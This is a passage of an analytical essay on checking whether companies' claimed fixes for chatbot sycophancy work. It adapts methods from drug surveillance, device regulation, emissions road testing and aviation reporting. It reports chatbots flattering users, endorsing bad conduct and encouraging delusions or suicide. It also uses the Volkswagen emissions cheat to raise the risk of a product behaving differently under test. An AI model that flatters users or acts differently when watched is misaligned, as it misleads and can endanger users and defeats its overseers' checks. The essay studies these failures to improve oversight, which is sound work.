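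The 2014 warnings had no statistically significant effect on the trend, but their estimated effect, an extra fall of 0.3% a month, was slightly larger than the 0.2% for 2018. The 2014 estimate was also less certain, no doubt partly because the data included only one year before the warnings. It would be wrong to conclude that the 2018 rules worked and the 2014 warnings did not.

The main assumption is that the old trend would have continued without the fix. Analysts must also know when the fix took effect and measure the rate the same way throughout. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) advises deciding in advance whether to expect a jump, a change in slope or both, because trying several patterns makes it more likely that an effect will be found by chance. Analysts should also check for seasonal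 patterns and for correlation between neighbouring weeks, because that correlation can make a result look more certain than it is.

Companies change chatbots so often that these assumptions may not hold. Hughes and colleagues followed a common recommendation for monthly data, which is to have at least 12 measurements on each side of the change. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it warmer about a week later, and updated it for users in distress on 3 October. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* explains that the statistical model can include extra terms for a second change. However, it needs at least two measurements in a period to estimate a slope. Weekly tests would have provided only one or two measurements between the launch and the warmer version, while daily tests would have provided about seven.

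Taking more measurements can't separate the effects of changes made on the same day. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used an interrupted time series analysis of daily posts on r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a forum about AI companions, with the GPT-5 launch as the break. OpenAI changed much else in ChatGPT that day, so a jump in such a series can't be attributed to the new model's tone alone.

Routing can also create a false improvement. Suppose a company starts sending emotional conversations to a different model that is just as sycophantic. The original model's sycophancy rate drops from 10% to 5% because it no longer handles those conversations, but users get no benefit. The auditor should measure the rate for the whole product. Retiring a model can also make a newer one look worse. If people who relied on GPT-4o for companionship have to move to a newer model, that model's rate may jump even though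 its behaviour hasn't changed.

### Comparing with an unaffected product

A comparison product can show what would have happened without the fix. Suppose sycophancy falls from 10% to 6% in the chatbot with the fix, and from 8% to 7% in a rival without one. Difference-in-differences subtracts the rival's change from the first chatbot's change:

effect = (6 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −3 percentage points

The method assumes that the first chatbot, without its fix, would also have fallen by one point, to 9%. It ended at 6%, so the analyst credits the fix with the other three points. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind this step:

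- **Parallel trends:** without the fix, both products would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe this directly, but similar movements in the months before the fix make it more believable. It also depends on the scale. If both products would have changed by the same proportion instead, the first would have fallen by an eighth, to 8.75%, and the effect would be 2.75 points.
- **Consistency:** the "after" figure really describes the product with the fix, and the rival really had no fix. If only half of users had received the update, the result would understate its effect on them.
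- **No anticipation:** the fix had no effect before its official date. If the company had already changed the system prompt, or was trying out the new model on some users, the "before" figure would include part of the improvement.

Outsiders can't always tell whether the last two hold. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied an AI tool that the platform had tested on some users for about six months before its full launch. The researchers did not know how the test period differed from the launch, so they used the start of testing as the date of the change in their time series. After that date, the trend in petitions' outcomes seemed to improve in countries with the tool, and this might have been attributed to the tool if the researchers had not also seen an improvement in the comparison countries.

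Good comparison products are hard to find for chatbots. A rival may copy the fix or release its own update in the same week. Users may also switch products. If people who enjoy flattery leave the fixed chatbot for the rival, its rate falls and the rival's rises, so the fix looks better than it is. If the rival retires its model during the study, the comparison ends.

If a fix applies only to the chat interface, a tester could use the same company's API as the comparison, but would first need to check that the API had not changed too. After OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in ChatGPT, a developer in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in API replies, though one complaint is weak evidence of a change.

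For tests on fixed prompts, a dated snapshot of an old model is a better comparison because it should not change. If its score moves, the grader or the procedure has probably changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* used GPT-4o this way. But a snapshot has no ordinary users, so it can't be used to correct for changes in how people use the live product.

Removing a change can also help identify its effect. If sycophancy rises when a company introduces an update and falls when the company removes it, coincidence is less likely. The April 2025 rollback could have been such a test, but OpenAI had changed the system prompt the night before, and outsiders had no series of measurements to compare.

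### Keeping some people on the old version

A holdback group is a random share of users who stay on the old version for a time after everyone else gets the new one. It provides direct evidence of what would have happened without the fix, so analysts don't have to assume that a trend would have continued or that a rival model is comparable. News stories, holidays and other updates affect both groups, so any difference between them is due to either the fix or chance.

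A chatbot company can assign versions by account, so it can withhold a fix from a random group of users. Regulators can seldom do this with a drug warning, because they normally send it to everyone concerned. On the day of a fix, for example, OpenAI could leave a random 0.1% of ChatGPT accounts on the old version for four weeks. With the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025, that would be about 700,000 people. Detecting a fall in the rate of a behaviour from 10% to 6% takes about 720 conversations per group, each from a different person. A group of 700,000 could also supply the roughly 50,000 responses needed to check a fix for a much rarer behaviour.

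The company would have to assign whole accounts to one group or the other, because a person's saved memories and past chats can affect later replies. It would also have to keep the old system prompt, filters and routing rules for the holdback group. If it retrained the router for the new model and used that router for everyone, the holdback group would get a combination of model and router that nobody had used before the fix. Later updates unrelated to sycophancy should go to both groups.

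Random assignment makes the two groups of people comparable, but their conversations may still come to differ. Suppose the new version is less flattering and lonely users talk to it less. Emotional conversations then make up a smaller share of use in that group, and its overall rate of sycophancy falls for the same reason as in the opening example. The company should therefore publish both the rate in each kind of conversation and the share of all assigned people, including those who left, who received a sycophantic reply. The second figure includes the effect of people using the chatbot less, which may matter more for their welfare.

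The ethical objection is that the company would knowingly leave people with a flawed product. This objection is decisive if the flaw is dangerous. No company should keep a random group on a version that encourages suicide to measure the benefit of the fix. Excluding people who have shown signs of distress would reduce the danger, but the result would no longer apply to the people who most need the fix. Users also may not know they are in an experiment, and someone losing touch with reality may be unable to give meaningful consent.

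The objection is weaker for ordinary flattery, especially when it is unclear whether the new version is better. A fix can make a model needlessly harsh, as Anthropic found when it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back. The holdback group would also just keep the version everyone had the day before. Gradual rollouts already leave some people on the old version for hours or days, but outsiders usually learn nothing useful from them. If the company randomized the rollout order and recorded it, it could use that period as a short experiment with no extra delay for anyone.

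For dangerous flaws, the company could instead run both versions on the same recent messages and show users only the safer version's replies. It could then compare the replies without exposing anyone to the worse version, but it couldn't learn how people would have reacted to the replies they didn't see. A longer holdback should have a fixed end date, an independent committee that can stop it early, and a way for users to leave.

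Early A/B tests are a brief version of this design. OpenAI used such tests to measure GPT-5's fall in sycophancy in live traffic, but called the results preliminary. They can't show what happened after people had used GPT-5 for months, or after OpenAI changed it again. OpenAI could have learned more by keeping some of the GPT-4o group on that model for a few weeks after launch, and many of them would have been glad to stay.

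### Checking that a fix lasts

OpenAI changed GPT-5's personality about a week after launch because users had found it too formal. In the announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI promised "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start', not flattery". It also said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous GPT-5 personality, but gave no figures there. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that the company had not explained how praising what users type differs from sycophancy.

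The answer depends on the definition. A test of unearned praise would count "Good question" whenever the question was ordinary, but a test of whether the model endorses bad conduct would not. If OpenAI's graders treated such phrases as acceptable warmth, the phrases could have become much more common without raising the score. An outsider should therefore use the definition from before the update, and report praise and endorsement separately.

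A test can also find no rise without ruling one out. Suppose a company tests 500 responses from each version and finds sycophancy in 5% of both. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have risen by about half. To have a good chance of ruling out a rise of one percentage point or more, the company would need about 7,500 responses from each version.

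Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss a gradual rise. If five updates each added one percentage point, the rate would double from 5% to 10%, but every comparison might show no rise. Tests should also compare each new version with the one released as the fix, using stored answers from that version if the company has withdrawn it.

EMA's timetable of 12 to 24 months is too slow for a product whose tone can change several times in half a year. Weekly tests are more suitable, but they need a rule for when to raise an alarm. An ordinary significance test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, run every week, would have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold would reduce that risk, but it would miss a slow relapse in which no single week's result looks alarming.

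A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, deals with this by adding up small excesses from week to week. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. The rule is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

where *x*ₜ is the number of sycophantic replies in week *t*, *k* is an allowance slightly above the normal number, and *S* starts at zero. Weeks above the allowance push the sum up and weeks below it bring it down, but never below zero. The tester raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit chosen in advance.

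Suppose a tester collects 400 replies a week, and the fix has reduced sycophancy to 5%, or about 20 replies. To detect a rise to 7%, or 28 replies, the tester sets *k* halfway between the two counts, at 24, and sets an alarm for when the sum exceeds 12.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic replies | 19 | 26 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 13 |

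The alarm goes off in week 5. None of these weeks is very unusual by itself, since chance alone would produce 29 or more sycophantic replies in about 3% of weeks. With these settings, the tester would take about four weeks on average to detect a rise to 7%, and would get a false alarm only once in several years. A sudden relapse to 12%, or 48 replies, would normally trigger the alarm in the first week.

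The rule depends on knowing the normal rate. If the tester assumes 5% but the true rate after the fix is 6%, the rule will produce a false alarm after about three months on average. One week of 400 replies measures a 5% rate only to within about two percentage points, so the tester should set the baseline from about ten weeks of replies, which reduces the margin to 0.7 points. Some of OpenAI's updates have come less than ten weeks apart. If the product changes before the baseline is set, the tester can collect more replies by rerunning the prompts on the same day.

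After an alarm, the tester should first regrade some of the old answers, in case the grader has become stricter, and then check whether the model changed around the time the sum began to climb. A second batch of unused prompts would show whether the rise is real. If it is, the tester can add the date to the record of the claimed fix and ask the company what it changed that week.

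## Where drug surveillance fits language models badly

A warfarin tablet contains the same active ingredient today as it did in the 1950s, so a regulator can add this year's reports of bleeding to those of every earlier year. Reports about ChatGPT don't accumulate this way, because complaints made a month apart may concern different systems.

If a regulator receives three reports a year of a rare drug reaction, it has 30 after ten years. A chatbot version that drew reports at the same rate but lasted only six weeks would have about a 30% chance of drawing any. Popular chatbots have far more users than most drugs, so common flaws can still produce enough reports. To detect rare harms, analysts would have to pool reports from several versions, after testing whether those versions behave alike. The company may also have withdrawn the version responsible by the time a pattern is visible, and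 then nobody outside the company can confirm the flaw or the fix.

### Dose, doctor and diagnosis

A prescription record might show that a patient received 20 mg a day for 30 days. If patients on 40 mg have more side effects, that is some evidence against the drug. It isn't clear what the dose of a chatbot would be. It could be the number of messages, the hours spent or the number of flattering replies. Counting messages would assign the same dose to someone who sends 100 about a spreadsheet and someone who sends 100 about a divorce, even though their exposure is very different.

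Users also shape their own exposure, because each reply depends on what they just wrote. A person who is becoming delusional may write more, and in ways that draw worse replies, so even if the heaviest users were the most unwell, that would not show whether the heavy use or the illness came first. Drug researchers have a similar problem because sicker patients often get higher doses, but the researchers can usually adjust for the diagnosis. Sentinel's partners, for example, hold records of both prescriptions and diagnoses. A chatbot company has the conversation but seldom learns what happened to the person afterwards.

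A doctor chooses who gets a prescription drug, sees some of those patients again and can stop the treatment. Nobody does this for a chatbot's users. But a change to a hosted model takes effect whether or not anyone reads the announcement, while Europe's valproate warnings could work only if doctors and patients followed them.

Many drug harms also have an agreed diagnosis. Doctors can look for myocarditis with blood tests and heart scans, but there is no such test for excessive agreement. Even the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues often disagreed about what counts as sycophantic. The right amount of agreement depends on the occasion, since "This is wonderful" suits a child's drawing better than a loan application. It probably also depends on culture, because a manager who opens every criticism with praise may seem polite in one country and evasive in another.

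A company with users in many countries could therefore report a global fall in sycophancy that some users experience as an improvement and others as rudeness. To show these differences, it could have raters from each country judge conversations in their own language and publish each country's results separately. Drug surveillance probably fits flaws in conversations about suicide or psychosis better than it fits flattery, because clinicians who graded such replies for OpenAI agreed with one another in most cases.

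### What is easier to check in a chatbot

An outsider can rerun a bad conversation from its transcript thousands of times, so a single complaint can be enough to estimate how often the model gives the bad reply and to compare that rate before and after a fix. If the bad reply appears on average once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The transcript also records the visible part of the exposure word for word, while drug investigators often have to trust that the patient took the tablets. (It leaves out the system prompt and any stored memories.)

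Finally, a company can replace a hosted model for everyone within about a day, as OpenAI did in April 2025. By contrast, many patients presumably still had Vioxx tablets at home after Merck withdrew the drug. Fast replacement gives testers a clear date for a before-and-after comparison, but the company can undo a fix just as fast.

### Copies and products the company does not control

These advantages depend on the company running the model on its own servers. Developers such as Meta publish the weights of some models, and anyone can download a copy. If the developer later releases a less sycophantic version, nobody has to install it, and the developer can't recall the old one. The owner of a copy may have retrained it, compressed it or written a new system prompt. An outsider can rerun prompts on the original weights indefinitely, but this proves little about an altered copy on someone else's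 computer, which also holds any transcripts.

Products that other firms build on a hosted model raise similar problems. A companion app might send its users' messages to OpenAI's API along with its own instructions and stored memories. A user's screenshot wouldn't show these additions, so an outsider who typed the same words into the API would be testing a different system. The app may also use a dated snapshot of the model, in which case a fix to the newest version won't reach the app's users until the app's maker switches versions or OpenAI retires the snapshot.

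Bommasani and colleagues suggest measuring the use of open models through the companies that distribute them. Download sites could publish download counts, and services that run the models could publish the number of queries or users. These figures would provide a rough denominator, but download counts can't show how much people used a model or how they changed it. Usage information is also scarce for closed models. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 15% for transparency about the effects of their models after release, their lowest score in any area.

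### Change plans for medical devices

Medical devices that contain AI also change after approval, and American law has let the FDA approve some of these changes in advance since December 2022. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a description of each planned change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The protocol has to state in advance what results the changed device must achieve. (The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025.)

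The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The makers also had to confirm that the update was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

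A plan like this would partly answer the complaint that AI companies choose their metrics after seeing the results. Before retraining a model, a company might commit to cutting how often the model endorses bad conduct from 50% to 30% of test cases, using prompts kept out of training, without making the model less likely to accept true corrections. If the update missed either target, the company could not release it under the plan. For medical devices, the commitment is legally binding. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law if it sells the device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

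The device rules also guard against gradual decline. Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the older one as it was before those changes. The same rule for chatbots would stop a series of small updates from moving the baseline.

But change plans suit routine updates better than urgent repairs. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to adopt such plans, points out that they cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee their changes. OpenAI might have filed a plan for the April 2025 update, but it could hardly have filed one for repairing a flaw it had not expected. The FDA also wants plans to contain only a few specific changes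 that stay within the device's intended use, and it is hard to say what falls outside ChatGPT's intended use.

Outsiders would still have to trust the company to some extent. The manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the full results in its own records, and the FDA recommends giving users a summary. General-purpose chatbots also don't need the FDA's approval, so lawmakers would first have to require companies to file a plan. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes must be.

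### Road tests after the Volkswagen case

Targets set in advance don't help if the product behaves differently during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. The software detected tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

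Routine government testing had missed the excess emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, discovered them by testing cars on the road. In 2014 it published results showing that some Volkswagen models emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, and it alerted regulators.

The repairs that followed closely resemble a claimed fix. Volkswagen had to submit its proposed modifications to the EPA and California's air regulator, which approved or rejected them for each group of cars. They approved the first in January 2017, rejected one for Passats with manual gearboxes that September, and were still approving others in July 2018. AI companies can announce a sycophancy fix without a regulator first agreeing that it works.

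Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass an emissions test on real roads, with measuring equipment attached to the car. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports on 117 cars that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested on the road. Most of the diesel cars approved under the older rules emitted far more nitrogen oxides than their limits of 180 or 80 milligrams per kilometre, and some emitted several grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the limits for the road test.

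Those limits include an allowance for measurement error, which regulators have reduced as the equipment has improved. A diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams was at first allowed to emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. By September 2023, the newest standard allowed 1.1 times the laboratory limit, or 88 milligrams. A regulator could likewise start with a wide margin for grader models and narrow it as they become more accurate.

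Road testing would add a right to check the product in ordinary use. EU rules allow third parties to test cars already on the road, according to a regulation on EUR-Lex, and cars must comply for five years or 100,000 kilometres, according to DieselNet's EU guide to the test. The equivalent for a chatbot would be permission to run tests through the chat interface for as long as the product is on sale. Companies now largely deny this permission in their terms of service.

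The road test still excludes some driving because it counts only trips within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style. Suarez-Bertoa, Valverde and colleagues (2019) therefore tested 19 vehicles outside those ranges in *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions*. An official chatbot test limited to 20 turns would likewise miss conversations that last all night.

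Chatbots are also harder to test in secret than cars. A researcher can rent a car and drive it where the manufacturer can't watch, but every prompt to a hosted chatbot reaches the company's servers. Testers can also physically measure a car's nitrogen oxide emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but no legislature has set a limit on how often a chatbot may flatter people.

### Confidential reports in aviation

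Employees may suspect a flaw before any outsider can test for it, as some at OpenAI did in April 2025. Aviation has long collected this kind of knowledge through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the system partly to an October 1974 incident that United Airlines discussed only internally, and that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December.

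The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report voluntarily to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA's analysts remove everything that identifies the reporter and destroy the original report. Reporting within ten days usually lets someone who broke a rule unintentionally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hasn't found them in violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

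By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. NASA can't order such repairs. Its public database is also poorly suited to measuring how often things go wrong, because fewer than 20% of reports enter it, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and voluntary reports are subject to reporting bias.

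A similar system for AI could take reports from engineers, contractors who rate replies, and staff at firms that build on another company's model. If several of them reported that a fix failed in long conversations, an independent body could publish a warning without naming anyone. Outsiders would then know what to test, and other companies using the same training method could check their own models.

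The aviation bargain would protect AI workers less well. It protects pilots who report mistakes from punishment by the regulator, but AI engineers have more to fear from their employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower laws cover only violations of the law. An employee who reported that a company had ignored its own safety policy might have no protection. Anonymity would also be harder to provide, because if only six people have seen an internal test result, the reporter may be easy to identify even with their name removed.

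### Monitoring by capability

Drug regulators organise their evidence by product. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues for an alternative to the usual hospital practice of monitoring an AI system separately for each task. That practice comes from older models trained for one job, such as predicting sepsis, on data from a particular group of patients. Such models predictably get worse as patients change. A general language model has no single task or patient group to drift away from, and it uses the same abilities in many tasks.

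They would therefore group the checks by capability, such as summarising, translating or answering clinical questions. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up appointments and draft discharge instructions. Each task produces too few complaints about missing information to stand out. Together, the complaints show that the model leaves things out when the input is too long.

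Pooling complaints across tasks makes it easier to tell a real increase from chance. In a made-up example, a hospital normally expects three such complaints per task and gets six. For a single task, chance alone would produce a count that high about 8% of the time. Across all three tasks, the hospital would expect nine complaints and get 18, and chance alone would produce a total that high only about 0.5% of the time.

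Kellogg and colleagues list sycophancy among the things to monitor, and their argument about tasks also applies to products. If the same model runs a tutoring service, a companion app and a coding tool, it may readily accept false premises in all three, and three separate investigations could each miss the problem. They also recommend checking related models when a weakness is found in one, since developers train them in similar ways.

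Products that share a capability can still behave differently, which is the best objection to pooling by capability. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT accepted the user's framing far more often in the chat interface than through the API. A company can also apply a fix to only one product, for instance by changing its system prompt. If sycophancy then fell in the tutoring service and rose in the companion app, a pooled figure might not change. Even Kellogg and colleagues would keep separate oversight for very high-risk uses, and they accept that one repair may not work for every task. Pooling by capability is therefore a good way to discover a flaw, but checking a claimed fix still requires testing each product the claim covers.

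### Would drug-style oversight be too slow or too costly?

OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users within a week, while the first evaluation of a European drug warning may take one to two years. Dai and colleagues point out that complaints on social media were enough to prompt the withdrawal, without any formal reporting system.

Cost is a further objection. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years. Few people would want to spend that much on handling reports that a model praises users too much.

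Most of the delay in drug safety surveillance comes from waiting for patients to fall ill and for records to arrive. The statistical methods can run much faster. Weekly tests with a cumulative sum can detect a small relapse in about a month. Social media exposes a flaw quickly only when the flaw is common and easy to share, as the April flattery was.

Bommasani and colleagues expect the benefits of the cyber reports to far exceed their cost. They note that companies incur reporting costs only when something goes wrong, and they recommend starting with a narrow set of harms. Routine measurement costs even less, because grader models can score large samples of conversations cheaply.

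The objection is a good reason not to build a full drug-style surveillance system for ordinary flattery, since weekly tests and a public log of versions would probably be enough. It is much less convincing for replies that encourage suicide or delusions. Such replies are too rare for small tests to find, and the people affected may never complain, so finding them will probably take reports from relatives and clinicians, access to usage records, and months of follow-up.
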